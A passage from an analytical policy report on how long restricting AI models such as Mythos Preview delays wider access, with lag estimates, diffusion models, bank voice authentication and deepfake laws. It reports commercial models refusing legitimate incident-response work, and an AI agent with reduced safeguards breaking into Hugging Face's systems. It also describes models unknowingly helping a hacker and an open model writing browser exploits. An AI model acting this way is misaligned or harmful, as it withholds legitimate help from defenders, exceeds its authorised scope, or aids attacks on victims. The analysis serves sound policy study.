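If the lag of 4 to 7 months also held for Mythos Preview, an open model would have matched it between early August and early November 2026. AISI warns against this kind of projection. Its figures cover closed models up to February 2026, and in April Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had measured. The earlier pattern doesn't show how long open developers need to repeat a jump of that size.

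A later estimate in *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts the lag in hacking ability at 6 to 7 months as of 16 October, compared with an average of four months for general ability in May. In October, the leading open model was GLM-5.3. The lag places its hacking ability at the level reached between mid-March and mid-April. Mythos Preview appeared on 7 April, within that period, so the estimate alone doesn't settle whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with it or had only reached the level of March. No open-weight model has been confirmed to match Mythos Preview, although one may.

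The remaining gap looks small for at least one kind of work. Epoch AI next reported, on 29 October, that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases of the browser before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per exploit. In an earlier experiment, Opus 4.6 had nearly always failed to write Firefox exploits, while Mythos Preview had succeeded. The two experiments used different flaws and methods, so they don't show that the models are equal, but an open model can now do some of what led Anthropic to restrict its own.

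### Is the restriction moot?

Tom Uren, who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, argued in June that the debate over Mythos had already become pointless. His article, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), starts with a hacker who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He was so bad at covering his tracks that he edited his CV on a machine he was attacking from. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged only ten violations in total, because they couldn't distinguish his attacks from authorised testing.

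Uren believes that the same man could now manage with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model running on his own computer. In his view, only the user's intent separates criminal hacking from legitimate security work, so strong filters on commercial models won't achieve much. He calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 at home.

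His example is stronger evidence against filters than against vetting, because any customer could use those two models and nobody had checked what the hacker did for a living. In its present programme, Anthropic draws the same conclusion as Uren about intent and asks for evidence of who the user is. The example also concerns models from late 2025. Uren cites a test in which the open-weight Kimi 2.5 did well on structured security tasks but was worse at finding and exploiting new flaws, the skill that sets Mythos apart. He accepts that open models couldn't yet run a whole campaign unaided. So in June he had shown that restricting Mythos wouldn't stop ordinary hacking, but he hadn't shown that it made no difference to more difficult hacking. Epoch AI's result with Firefox has since strengthened his case.

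Supporters of the restriction usually accept that open models will catch up. AISI describes the lag as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers have the same ability without safeguards. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without safeguards. Willison, who wasn't a partner and couldn't use the model himself, thought giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off. Uren also wants better defences, so the disagreement is over whether a few months' delay is worth the trouble.

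In the first two months, the roughly 50 initial partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, an average of about 200 each. Without the restriction, anyone could have looked for the same flaws at the same time. Anthropic didn't say in its June update how many of the flaws the partners had fixed, but it named checking, reporting and patching as the new bottleneck. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used open-source program curl, was already spending hours a day on security reports in April, many of them very good.

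Anthropic's limits on access to Mythos Preview also couldn't delay attackers by themselves. AISI ranks GPT-5.5's April jump in hacking ability alongside Mythos Preview's, and GPT-5.5 was widely available by June. So GPT-5.5's safeguards had to hold too, or attackers would have used that model instead.

A patch can help attackers, because developers of open-source software usually publish a fix before it reaches users, and anyone can study the change to find the flaw. Epoch AI's experiment relied on this delay. Mythos wrote an exploit for a known Windows flaw in 31 minutes, according to Axios. Finding a flaw early therefore helps defenders little if their users are slow to install the update.

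## How long the restrictions delayed wider access

OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2 in full, but an open substitute for the largest version appeared after six. GPT-3's waitlist lasted seventeen months, and a freely downloadable model of similar size appeared eight months after it ended. The length of a restriction is therefore a poor guide to how long a capability stays out of public hands, and neither length of time shows how much of the wait the restriction caused.

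### Three measures of delay

Let $t_0$ be the day a gated model first appears, $t_g$ the day its developer lifts the gate, and $t_s$ the day anyone can first download a substitute. Let $t_s^*$ be the day a substitute would have become available without the gate. This gives three measures:

- Gate length: $t_g - t_0$
- Diffusion lag: $t_s - t_0$
- Added delay: $t_s - t_s^*$

The developer decides the gate length, but the diffusion lag also depends on everyone else who might build, copy or leak a comparable model, and it can be negative. Seven months before OpenAI announced its restricted preview of Voice Engine, people had begun downloading a model that cloned voices from shorter samples. OpenAI's gate added no delay for anyone satisfied with that model's quality.

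Nobody can observe the added delay, because it depends on what would have happened without the gate. It can't exceed the lag between the gated model and its substitute, because the soonest the developer could have published the weights is the day the model appeared. It can be much shorter, as the GPT-3 case suggests. OpenAI wanted revenue from GPT-3 and would probably have kept the weights private even without a waitlist. In that case the waitlist delayed hosted access but not an open model. Shevlane estimates that the staged release of GPT-2 added a delay of four to seven months for malicious users. That is close to the six-month lag, which is plausible if OpenAI would otherwise have published everything in February.

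### Eleven gates compared

The table counts a model as a substitute if it could do roughly the same job, even if it did it less well.

| Capability | Gate | Gate began | First open substitute | Lag | What ended exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's voice cloning | Paper only | June 2018 | Jemine's toolbox, June 2019 | 12 months | Replication |
| GPT-2, largest version | Staged release | 14 February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, 22 August 2019 | 6 months | Replication |
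| GPT-3 | Waitlist, private weights | 11 June 2020 | GPT-J, June 2021 | 12 months | Independent model |
| DALL-E 2 | Invitations and waitlist | April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 4 months | Independent model |
| Stable Diffusion | Researchers only | 10 August 2022 | Leaked copy, 17 August 2022 | 7 days | Leak |
| VALL-E | Paper only | 5 January 2023 | Plachtaa's model, 14 August 2023 | 7 months | Replication |
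| LLaMA | Approved researchers | 24 February 2023 | Leaked copy, 3 March 2023 | 7 days | Leak |
| Voice Engine | Selected partners | 29 March 2024 | Plachtaa's model, 14 August 2023 | −7 months | Never exclusive |
| Kyutai's voice cloning | Encoder withheld | 3 July 2025 | CSM, already available | Negative | Never exclusive |
| VibeVoice | Code withdrawn | 5 September 2025 | Copies made from 25 August 2025 | −11 days | Withdrawal that failed |
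| Mythos Preview | Vetted access | 7 April 2026 | None confirmed | Almost 8 months so far | Still exclusive |

The lags with exact dates run from −7 to 12 months, and the median of all eleven cases is 4 months.

Under a stricter definition, a substitute counts only if it was as good as the gated model. GPT-2's lag then becomes 9 months, because OpenGPT-2 was slightly worse and the first equal was OpenAI's own final release. GPT-3's lag becomes at least 25 months, because even BLOOM, published in July 2022, was weaker on many English tests. The figures for Google's system and VALL-E become minimums, because there is no evidence that the copies matched the originals. Voice Engine is excluded because OpenAI published no scores to compare. The lags for the two leaks and the failed withdrawal stay the same, because those copies were identical to the originals. If Stable Diffusion still counts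 as a match for DALL-E 2, the median lag rises to about 6 months and the longest more than doubles.

The choice of cases affects the median as much as the standard does. Leaving out Mythos Preview because nobody has overtaken it yet would cut the original median from 4 months to about 2, which is why unfinished cases belong in the table. Leaving out the three gates that never had anything exclusive to protect would raise it to between 6 and 7 months. The cases are also famous, several of them because the gate failed. A model that a company quietly withheld and nobody ever matched would have no date to record and probably no news coverage, so the table probably understates the typical lag.

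### Turning test scores into months

Researchers who make general comparisons of open-weight and closed models avoid part of this problem because they measure many models instead of a few well-known episodes. They also have to decide when two models count as equal.

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it used the index to measure how many months open models took to reach the scores of the best closed models. The lag averaged 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3, but it varied widely. An open model took about 14 months to match GPT-4, released in March 2023, while Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model of its time.

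The index has some statistical noise, so Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if the difference in scores isn't significant. DeepSeek-V2, for example, counted as matching GPT-4 with a score of 125 to GPT-4's 126.

For its next estimate, in May 2026, Epoch AI went through the year day by day. For each day $t$ it took the best open model available and looked for $u(t)$, the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag is the average of the differences over the $N$ days:

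$$\text{average lag} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\big(t-u(t)\big).$$

Epoch AI drew random samples from its test results many times and recalculated the models' scores each time. It considered an open model to have plausibly caught up with an older closed model if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. By this standard, the average lag was four months. It rose to six months when Epoch AI used the same data but required the open model's score to be strictly higher.

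The rise from about three months to four is weak evidence that open models fell further behind. The newer figure falls within the older confidence interval, and Epoch AI changed its method between the two estimates.

A lag also grows every day until the next open model comes out, so quoting only the figure at release shows open models at their best. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and put the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier. Other well-known models were between 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B) and 175 days (Amazon's Ergo) behind at release.

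### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of how long open models took to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, vary widely with the test used. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, 130 days later. Raschka's index counts R1 as caught up on that day. Using their own selection of tests, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that only an updated R1 closed the gap, after 8.5 months. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that no open model had matched o1 after 11 months on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks.

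Open models tend to lag further behind closed ones on benchmarks with secret questions. *How far behind are open models* sets score levels on each of 17 benchmarks, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model reaching a level and the first open model reaching it. The lag was roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train on material that resembles published questions, which probably raises open models' scores more than closed models'. Part of the difference may also arise because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty installation can lower the scores.

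Sources also disagree about whether open models are catching up. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras, measure how long open models took to match an early leader in each, and conclude that the time roughly halves from one era to the next. Their latest figures are 4.8 and 6 months. This trend rests on only three eras and depends on which models and tests represent each one. They also concede that they prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for daily work, although the open Kimi K3 scores higher on their tests. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* agrees that K3 narrowed the gap, from a debated 6 to 9 months to perhaps 3 to 5.

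Open models lag closed ones by a similar amount when measured by the length of the tasks they can complete. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trends to measurements by the evaluation group METR and finds a lag of about 4.4 months. The closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks $2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$ times as long. This difference doesn't hinder a criminal whose task is well within the open models' range.

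Most of these estimates give the age of the closed models that today's open models have matched. A developer deciding whether to restrict a new model wants to know how long others will take to match it, and can only assume that past lags are a guide. Almost all the estimates also measure the lag from public release. Cloutier and colleagues count 218 days between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. Measuring from the end of training would increase GPT-4's lag from 14 months to about 21 months.

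Someone who has a model's weights may still lack the hardware to run it. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best AI models within a year. That lag is a better measure of when misuse at home becomes possible than the release date of a model that only a data centre can run.

These general figures are useful as a baseline, but they don't measure the effect of a safety gate. The public could already use most of the closed models in the comparison through hosted services, and their developers had commercial reasons to keep the weights private. If competent rivals need three to ten months to match a new model anyway, a developer that withholds its weights can expect its exclusivity to last about that long, however strictly it screens applicants.

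### Why GPT-3 took two years

The most detailed study of a single lag is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier completed in late 2022. He examined GPT-3 and eight similar models and interviewed or corresponded with about 30 experts.

Cottier counts 23 months from the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 to the first successful replication, Meta's OPT-175B, in May 2022. He accepts OPT-175B as equally good because its average accuracy across 14 tests was only about 2% lower, just within his threshold. But Meta gave the weights only to approved researchers. Cottier was 90% confident that in mid-November 2022, 29 months after the waitlist opened, the public still couldn't immediately download a model uncontroversially better than GPT-3.

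DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had trained a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but didn't publish a paper about it for another year. Cottier identified nine models of GPT-3's class that other organisations built before OPT-175B, and none of them made its weights widely accessible. The long lag therefore wasn't due to OpenAI's restrictions alone. The developers of those nine models also withheld them, for their own reasons.

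Most other people could not afford to train a model like GPT-3. Cottier estimates that the computing for its final training run cost $12 million, or $49 million including failed attempts and earlier experiments. By 2022, Meta could do the equivalent for $1.7 million and $6 million respectively, largely because of better chips. These estimates are rough (the 90% range for the $49 million figure is $15 million to $130 million), but the cost fell substantially even allowing for that uncertainty.

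Cottier believes that delaying publication also significantly slowed the spread of powerful models. He thinks OpenAI delayed its GPT-3 paper by about four months and DeepMind its Gopher paper by nine, partly to postpone wide access to such models. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, he estimates that knowing about GPT-3 sped up similar work at Google and DeepMind by six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. Competitors learn from an announcement that an expensive idea works, so publishing a paper about a withheld model may shorten the delay that withholding it creates.

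It is also hard to know what would have happened if GPT-3 had not been published. Cottier made three estimates of when experts would have expected such a model: June 2022 from the average growth in training computation, July 2020 from the most ambitious projects, and May 2021 from one researcher's remark. His weighted average is April 2021, 11 months after GPT-3 was published. The first two estimates are based on the same trend but are almost two years apart, so any claim about added delay that is precise to the month is questionable.

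### What shortens a lag

An open substitute can arrive by several routes, and a gate usually blocks only some of them. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models each route as a random event with a constant rate $\lambda_j$ per month. If the routes are independent, the expected time until the first one succeeds is

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots+\lambda_k}.$$

Suppose that a leak alone would take 24 months on average, replication 12, and an unrelated rival model 24. The expected time until the first of these happens is 6 months. A developer that made leaks impossible would extend this to only 8 months. Real routes aren't fully independent, since a published discovery can speed up both replication and rival projects, but the example shows why blocking one route often adds little delay.

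When developers have to train a substitute from scratch, the cost of training predicts the lag fairly well. The Brown students copied GPT-2 in six months with about $50,000 worth of computing per training run, while a model of GPT-3's size took two years and millions of dollars. But the lag depends on the cost relative to what other developers can spend. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two leading Chinese open-model companies combined. Open models still stayed within months of the closed ones.

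This may be partly because these companies learn from the closed models directly. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger hosted model and trains its own model on the answers. Epoch AI judges from patchy evidence that this can reduce the computing needed severalfold, but not tenfold. It also notes that a laboratory could make distillation harder by offering its best models only to selected customers. If so, vetted access lengthens the lag even though it doesn't change who can get the weights. Mythos Preview's long run without a confirmed open rival is consistent with that effect, but equally consistent with the model simply being hard to build.

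Publishing a method seems to save others weeks or months more often than years. Google's cloning system, VALL-E, GPT-2 and GPT-3 all came with papers, and their lags still ranged from 6 months to more than 25 under the stricter standard. Cottier estimates that using GPT-3's published training settings saved EleutherAI about one month on GPT-NeoX-20B. The lack of open training code delayed the same project by about two months, but it delayed Meta by only two weeks because Meta had more engineers. Papers may matter more when the idea is the hard part. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

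Code can spread even when a developer holds back the model it was written for. Nvidia published training software in 2019 without the weights of its own model, and other developers later used that software to train OPT-175B, GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade, in which each published tool, dataset or smaller model makes the next replication easier.

If a suitable base model is already public, the remaining work takes days or weeks. Alpaca appeared 17 days after Meta announced LLaMA. People were sharing models of real faces within three months of the DreamBooth paper because they could start from Stable Diffusion. For abilities that need only fine-tuning, the timing of wider access depends mainly on when the base model is released, and later restrictions on the specialised version can do little to delay it.

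Commercial motives led companies to keep the weights of GPT-3 and most of its early rivals private, but also to sponsor open substitutes. Google lent processors to the students who copied GPT-2, and the cloud company CoreWeave, which wanted to test and learn about its own hardware, gave EleutherAI free computing. French research agencies, which had no product to sell, supported BLOOM with €3 million. Cottier considers such sponsorship the most important help that smaller groups received. Companies also change their minds about openness. Baidu, a Chinese company that had been committed to closed models, published an open one after DeepSeek's success, while Meta moved away from open releases after years of promoting them. A few such decisions can change the lag by months, even if developers' technical knowledge stays the same.

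The shortest delays occurred when many people had the weights. LLaMA and Stable Diffusion each leaked about a week after their developers began giving the files to outside researchers, whereas GPT-2's larger versions went to a few contracted partners and didn't leak. OPT-175B is a partial exception. Cottier thought that about a thousand researchers might be eligible for it, yet late in 2022 he saw no sign that leaks had helped spread such models. The full model was also far too large to run on a home computer, so a leaked copy would have been little use to most people who might have wanted one.

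## Whom the delay holds back, and what it buys

A four-month lag holds some abusers back longer than others. Some give up when a service blocks them, others switch to a different service the same day, and a well-funded group may already have had its own copy of the model. Defenders also differ in how quickly they can get a model and put it to use.

### Moving to another service

Suppose all voice-cloning fraud runs through one service. A new consent check there blocks 99% of abusers, and 90% of those it blocks move to a service without a check and carry on as before. Total abuse falls by only 9.9%, because $0.99 \times (1-0.90) = 0.099$. More generally, if a service hosts a share $s$ of all abuse, blocks a share $b$ of its abusers, and a share $x$ of the blocked abusers move elsewhere, total abuse falls by

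$$s\,b\,(1-x).$$

In the example, improving the check from 90% to 99% raises the reduction in total abuse only from 9% to 9.9%. If half of the blocked abusers moved elsewhere instead of 90%, the 99% check would reduce abuse by 49.5%. The vendor has little control over that share because it depends on what other vendors require. Four of the six services in the 2025 Consumer Reports assessment relied on customers' own declarations. A consent check would therefore prevent much more abuse as an industry rule than as one company's policy. If every hosted service had the same 99% check, blocked abusers would have to run an open-weight model themselves, and if 30% of them did so, total abuse would fall by 69%.

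Many casual abusers probably wouldn't bother to install a model. Someone who wants to embarrass a colleague with a fake voice message may try a second website, but setting up speech software takes an evening and some skill. Sexualised images surged on X once Grok could make them from a short prompt, which is evidence that effort deters casual abuse.

Commey applies the same reasoning to safeguards that users can remove from an open-weight model. Sophisticated users will remove them, but the safeguards may still stop people who don't know how. They also get in the way of legitimate security work. In the simplest version of his model, and leaving aside other benefits and permanent losses, safeguards are worthwhile if

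$$\delta\,m_O > \beta f d_O.$$

On the left, $m_O$ is the harm from casual misuse and $\delta$ is the share of it that the safeguards deter. On the right, $d_O$ is the defenders' capability, $f$ is the share of it they lose to the safeguards, and $\beta$ converts capability into harm prevented. Commey's baseline uses illustrative values of 62% for $\delta$ and 13% for $f$.

There is little direct evidence of abusers switching services. Civitai's ban on models of real people sent many of the files and the most committed users elsewhere, but nobody counted the people who gave up. A service can see that an abuser's account has become inactive without knowing where the person went. Commey recommends that companies offering hosted models collect data on users who move to substitutes and on banned users who return under new accounts. Researchers could also count fakes from several services before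 and after one of them tightened its rules, as Speechify did in September 2026.

One well-documented case of switching involved defenders. Commey reports that an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems in July 2026. OpenAI later identified an internal research model, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards, as mainly responsible. Hugging Face's response team wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the leading commercial models it tried first refused requests containing real attack commands and exploit code. The team finished the work with the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company. A single incident can't show how often this happens. Hugging Face still favoured safeguards on hosted models, but recommended keeping a vetted model in-house for work that hosted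 models refuse.

### Who gets a substitute first

Commey's main concern is that withholding a model may delay defenders more than the most dangerous attackers. A state agency or an organised criminal group can steal weights, buy access through intermediaries, or train its own model on a hosted model's answers. A volunteer who maintains open-source software usually can't do any of these. Vanya Cohen had similarly objected that the staged release of GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

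In the model, sophisticated adversaries wait a random time $T_S$ for an adequate substitute and defenders wait $T_D$. The waits follow exponential distributions with rates $\lambda_S$ and $\lambda_D$ per year, so the average waits are $1/\lambda_S$ and $1/\lambda_D$. Commey then adds up the time each group has access, giving less weight to later years through a discount rate $\rho$. If group $i$ gets access at time $T_i$, its discounted access is $e^{-\rho T_i}/\rho$. The average over all possible waits is

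$$A_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\rho(\lambda_i+\rho)}.$$

This number rises with $\lambda_i$, so restriction gives adversaries more access time than defenders exactly when $\lambda_S > \lambda_D$.

In Commey's baseline, adversaries get a substitute at a rate of 0.95 per year and defenders at 0.70, which correspond to average waits of about 12.6 and 17.1 months. With an assumed discount rate of 0.05, adversaries get 19 discounted years of access and defenders 18.67, a difference of one third of a discounted year, or about four months. At Commey's own discount rate of 0.35, access a year from now counts for about 70% as much as access today, and the adversaries' advantage shrinks to 0.18 of a discounted year. This advantage is an average, and at these rates of getting a substitute, defenders would still get one first about 42% of the time.

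Even if restriction gives adversaries an advantage, that alone doesn't favour open release, because release also reaches people who would otherwise have gone without the model. After one year of restriction, a share $e^{-\lambda_i}$ of group $i$ still lacks a substitute, and an immediate release would have made a difference to those people by then.

| Group | Rate per year | Share still without a substitute after a year |
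|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 39% |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% |
| Casual abusers | Close to 0 | Almost 100% |

Release helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries here, but it helps casual abusers most. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how many people are in each group and what they do with the model. If a model is much more useful for attack than for defence, even a small increase in adversaries' access can outweigh a large one for defenders. Developers also can't recall published weights if releasing them turns out to have been a mistake.

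Commey compares four policies with all these effects included: permanent control, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with almost no safeguards. He runs the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards is best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3%, and release with almost no safeguards in 6.8%. Commey chose the ranges for the assumptions, so these percentages are not probabilities. Permanent control is best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. It does best when casual misuse is severe. It is the best policy in 38.2% of combinations in the top quarter of his range for misuse and 2.5% in the bottom quarter.

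The model therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic or Kyutai chose correctly. It is more useful as a list of what a developer would need to know, though much of this is still unknown. According to Commey, nobody has measured how long sophisticated attackers need to get a substitute, or how much harm is done by people who could attack only after a public release.

### Whether defenders can finish in time

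Early access, as in Project Glasswing, helps only if defenders get their fixes installed before attackers catch up. Commey gives selected defenders an average deployment time of $1/\mu$. If the developer plans to release the model publicly after a time $\tau$, the chance that a defender finishes before both that release and the adversaries' substitute is

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda_S}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda_S)\tau}\right).$$

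The fraction is the chance that the defender beats the adversary with unlimited time, and the bracket accounts for the deadline.

For example, suppose adversaries wait 5.5 months on average, the midpoint of AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months, and defenders need 3 months on average. Defenders then have about a 65% chance of deploying first if the developer never releases the model. That chance falls to about 42% if the developer releases it after 2 months. Commey warns that the lag between two release dates isn't the same as the time an attacker needs.

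Speeding up the defenders can help more than extending the restriction. Extending the window from 2 months to 6 raises the chance from 42% to 62%. Keeping the window at 2 months but cutting the defenders' average deployment time from 3 months to 1 raises it to 77%, which is more than a permanent restriction would achieve with the slower defenders. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore do better to pay engineers to write and test patches than to hold the model back longer.

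Slow institutions can make a long restriction almost useless. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average, adversaries need three months, and the developer waits a year before releasing the model. The defenders' chance of finishing first is about 11%, and it would hardly improve even if the developer never released the model.

### Did banks stop trusting voices?

Some defenders don't need access to the model. A bank, for example, can stop accepting a customer's voice as a password. When OpenAI announced its restricted preview of Voice Engine on 29 March 2024, it urged institutions to phase out voice authentication for bank accounts and other sensitive information. It also called for policies to protect people's voices, public education about deceptive AI content, and better ways to trace where recordings and videos came from.

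Banks already had good evidence that voice authentication was weak. In 2023, reporters from Vice and *The Wall Street Journal* got past bank voice checks with cloned voices. Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication* describes how a *Guardian Australia* reporter then did the same to a system protecting Australian government accounts, using a clone trained on four minutes of speech. Sherrod Brown, who chaired the US Senate's banking committee, wrote to six large financial companies, including Charles Schwab, to ask what they were doing about voice-cloning fraud, according to Biometric Update's *6 US banks buttonholed on voice biometrics*.

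More than two years after OpenAI's appeal, several large institutions were still offering voice authentication. In May 2026, Charles Schwab's *Schwab voice ID Service* invited customers to get into their accounts by saying, "At Schwab, my voice is my password." The investment company Fidelity offered a similar service in July, and its competitor Vanguard did in August. The Irish bank AIB (*What is Voice ID?*) and HSBC in the United Arab Emirates (*Voice ID FAQs*) also offered one. In November, Lloyds Bank's *Voice ID* still explained to British customers how to enroll.

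Some governments also kept using voice checks. In July 2026, three years after the reporter's test, the Australian Government's *Australian Taxation Office voice authentication solution* still presented the tax office's voice check as a way to reduce identity theft. A British government notice, *Voice Identification Privacy Notice*, said in February 2025 that voice prints "cannot be replicated or stolen". It also mentioned a trial of a new enrollment process, so the service was recruiting users then.

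These examples show that OpenAI's advice was far from universally followed, but they can't show what share of banks ignored it, because a bank that drops voice authentication may delete the page about it.

These institutions' reassurances to customers mostly don't address voice cloning. HSBC explains that its system measures more than 100 physical and behavioural factors in how a person produces speech, rather than the sounds themselves. But over the telephone the system can only infer those factors from sound, and a good clone reproduces that sound. Fidelity says it stores an encrypted voiceprint that works only with its own system. This protects the customer if somebody steals the voiceprint, but a fraudster with a recording of the customer doesn't need it. Lloyds advises people who speak through a synthesiser not to enrol, because some machines share the same voice, but doesn't mention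 there that a fraudster could use a synthesiser too.

The banking industry's main answer is to combine voice with other checks. In American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*, Jim Mortensen, an adviser at the research firm Datos Insights, says experts have long known that voice checks could be fooled. He recommends adding a PIN or a security question, software that detects fakes, and data on how the customer types or swipes. Adam Gill of Stearns Bank also prefers adding checks to abandoning biometrics.

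How well this works depends on whether the bank requires all the checks or accepts any one of them. If a clone passes the voice check 80% of the time and a fraudster independently has the victim's PIN 10% of the time, a bank that requires both lets the fraudster in 8% of the time, only slightly less than the 10% for a bank that asks for the PIN alone. A bank that accepts either lets the fraudster in 82% of the time. Lloyds asks callers for their account details first, but after that the voice replaces other security information, and callers who fail the voice check can answer questions instead. For a fraudster who has the account details, this is closer to accepting either check than to requiring both.

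American Banker surveyed 125 executives at banks, credit unions and payment companies in March and April 2025. A third said they had experienced deepfake attacks and changed their processes, 47% were preparing, and 20% had no formal plan. The survey covered fake video as well as voices and didn't report how many institutions had dropped voice authentication. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that synthetic voice attacks on financial institutions rose about twentyfold in 2024. Without knowing how many attacks there were before the rise, or the losses, it is hard to judge whether keeping voice authentication was reckless or a tolerable risk for the convenience.

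Some suppliers left the market. Amazon stopped accepting new customers for its caller-recognition service in May 2025, and AWS's *Amazon Connect Voice ID speaker, watchlist, and fraudster management APIs* gives 20 May 2026 as the date support ended. Microsoft retired its Speaker Recognition service on 30 September 2025, according to Bedhiafi (2025), a volunteer moderator on the company's help site. Neither retirement shows that cloning was the reason. In Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*, the consultant Simon Marchand blames Amazon's lack of effort, and Amazon referred its customers to another supplier, Pindrop.

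The remaining suppliers have an obvious interest in keeping the technology in use. ValidSoft, a voice-biometrics company, rejected OpenAI's advice as misguided and called it a retreat in *Security Implications of OpenAI’s Voice Engine* (2024), published twelve days after OpenAI's appeal. OpenAI is also somewhat inconsistent. Its consent check for cloned voices now relies on the same kind of voice comparison that it told banks to abandon. But a fraudster who fools OpenAI's check with a synthetic voice gains little, because he must already have a clone, whereas one who fools a bank gets into an account.

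In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that it was "crazy" for institutions to still accept voiceprints. He also warned that someone else would release what OpenAI was holding back (Lichtenberg, 2025, *AI’s voice mimicking software is so powerful that Sam Altman is terrified*). Withholding Voice Engine gave banks no safe period to prepare, because the public already had voice-cloning models when OpenAI announced it.

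### Laws and likeness detection

Legislators also took longer to respond than the usual lag of a few months. The table lists the dates the main measures took effect.

| In force | Where | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2024 | England and Wales | Online Safety Act 2023 | Makes it a crime to share intimate images without consent, including fake ones |
| 8 February 2024 | United States | Federal Communications Commission ruling | Applies the limits on robocalls to AI-generated voices |
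| 1 July 2024 | Tennessee | ELVIS Act | Protects a person's voice as well as their name and image |
| 19 May 2025 | United States | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI fakes |
| February 2026 | England and Wales | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Makes it a crime to create fake intimate images of adults, or to request them |
| 19 May 2026 | United States | TAKE IT DOWN Act, second stage | Requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request |
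| 2 August 2026 | European Union | AI Act, transparency rules | Requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose it |
| December 2026 | European Union | Ban on nudification tools | Prohibits the tools themselves |

The robocall ruling came less than three weeks after the fake Biden calls. Finance Alliance's *How financial services firms can protect against AI fraud* explains that the ruling let the commission and state attorneys general act under an existing telephone law, without waiting for a new one. New legislation took years. The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law 33 months after Stability AI published Stable Diffusion, and platforms had another year before its removal rule applied. Tennessee's law took effect five years after Jemine's toolbox made voice cloning available to the public. US senators introduced the NO FAKES Act in July 2024 and again in April 2025. The bill would give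 everyone in the country a right over digital copies of their voice and appearance.

The laws also address different parts of the problem. Tennessee's law can reach companies whose tools are mainly for making unauthorised copies, so it bears on whether vendors check consent. The American and British criminal laws on intimate images mostly reach the people who make or share the images, whichever model they used. That includes someone using an open-weight model at home, whom no vendor can block, although the police first have to identify that person. The EU's disclosure rule works for advertisers and film studios, but fraudsters won't label their own fakes. Jakimenko (2026), in *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks*, complains that the EU's rules also omit identity verification.

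Platforms can look for fakes regardless of which tool made them. In October 2025, YouTube began offering likeness detection to creators in its partner programme. A creator submits an identity document and a short video of their face. YouTube then searches uploads for that face, shows the creator the matches, and lets them request removal. In September 2026 it added voice matching to make the results more accurate, as Macdonald (2026) reports in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*.

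A second kind of evidence, such as a voice match, helps because a platform compares each face with so many videos that even a low error rate produces many false matches. Suppose YouTube checks 10 million uploads for one creator and its face matching wrongly reports a match once in 100,000 comparisons, giving 100 false matches. If a voice check wrongly confirms 1% of those, only one remains. But a system that required both matches would miss a fake that combined the creator's face with somebody else's voice, so YouTube has to decide how much weight to give each.

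Likeness detection works like ElevenLabs' list of blocked voices, except that people can add themselves. It acts only on YouTube and only after publication, so it misses cloned voices in phone calls and fake pictures in school group chats.

### Toner's case for adapting

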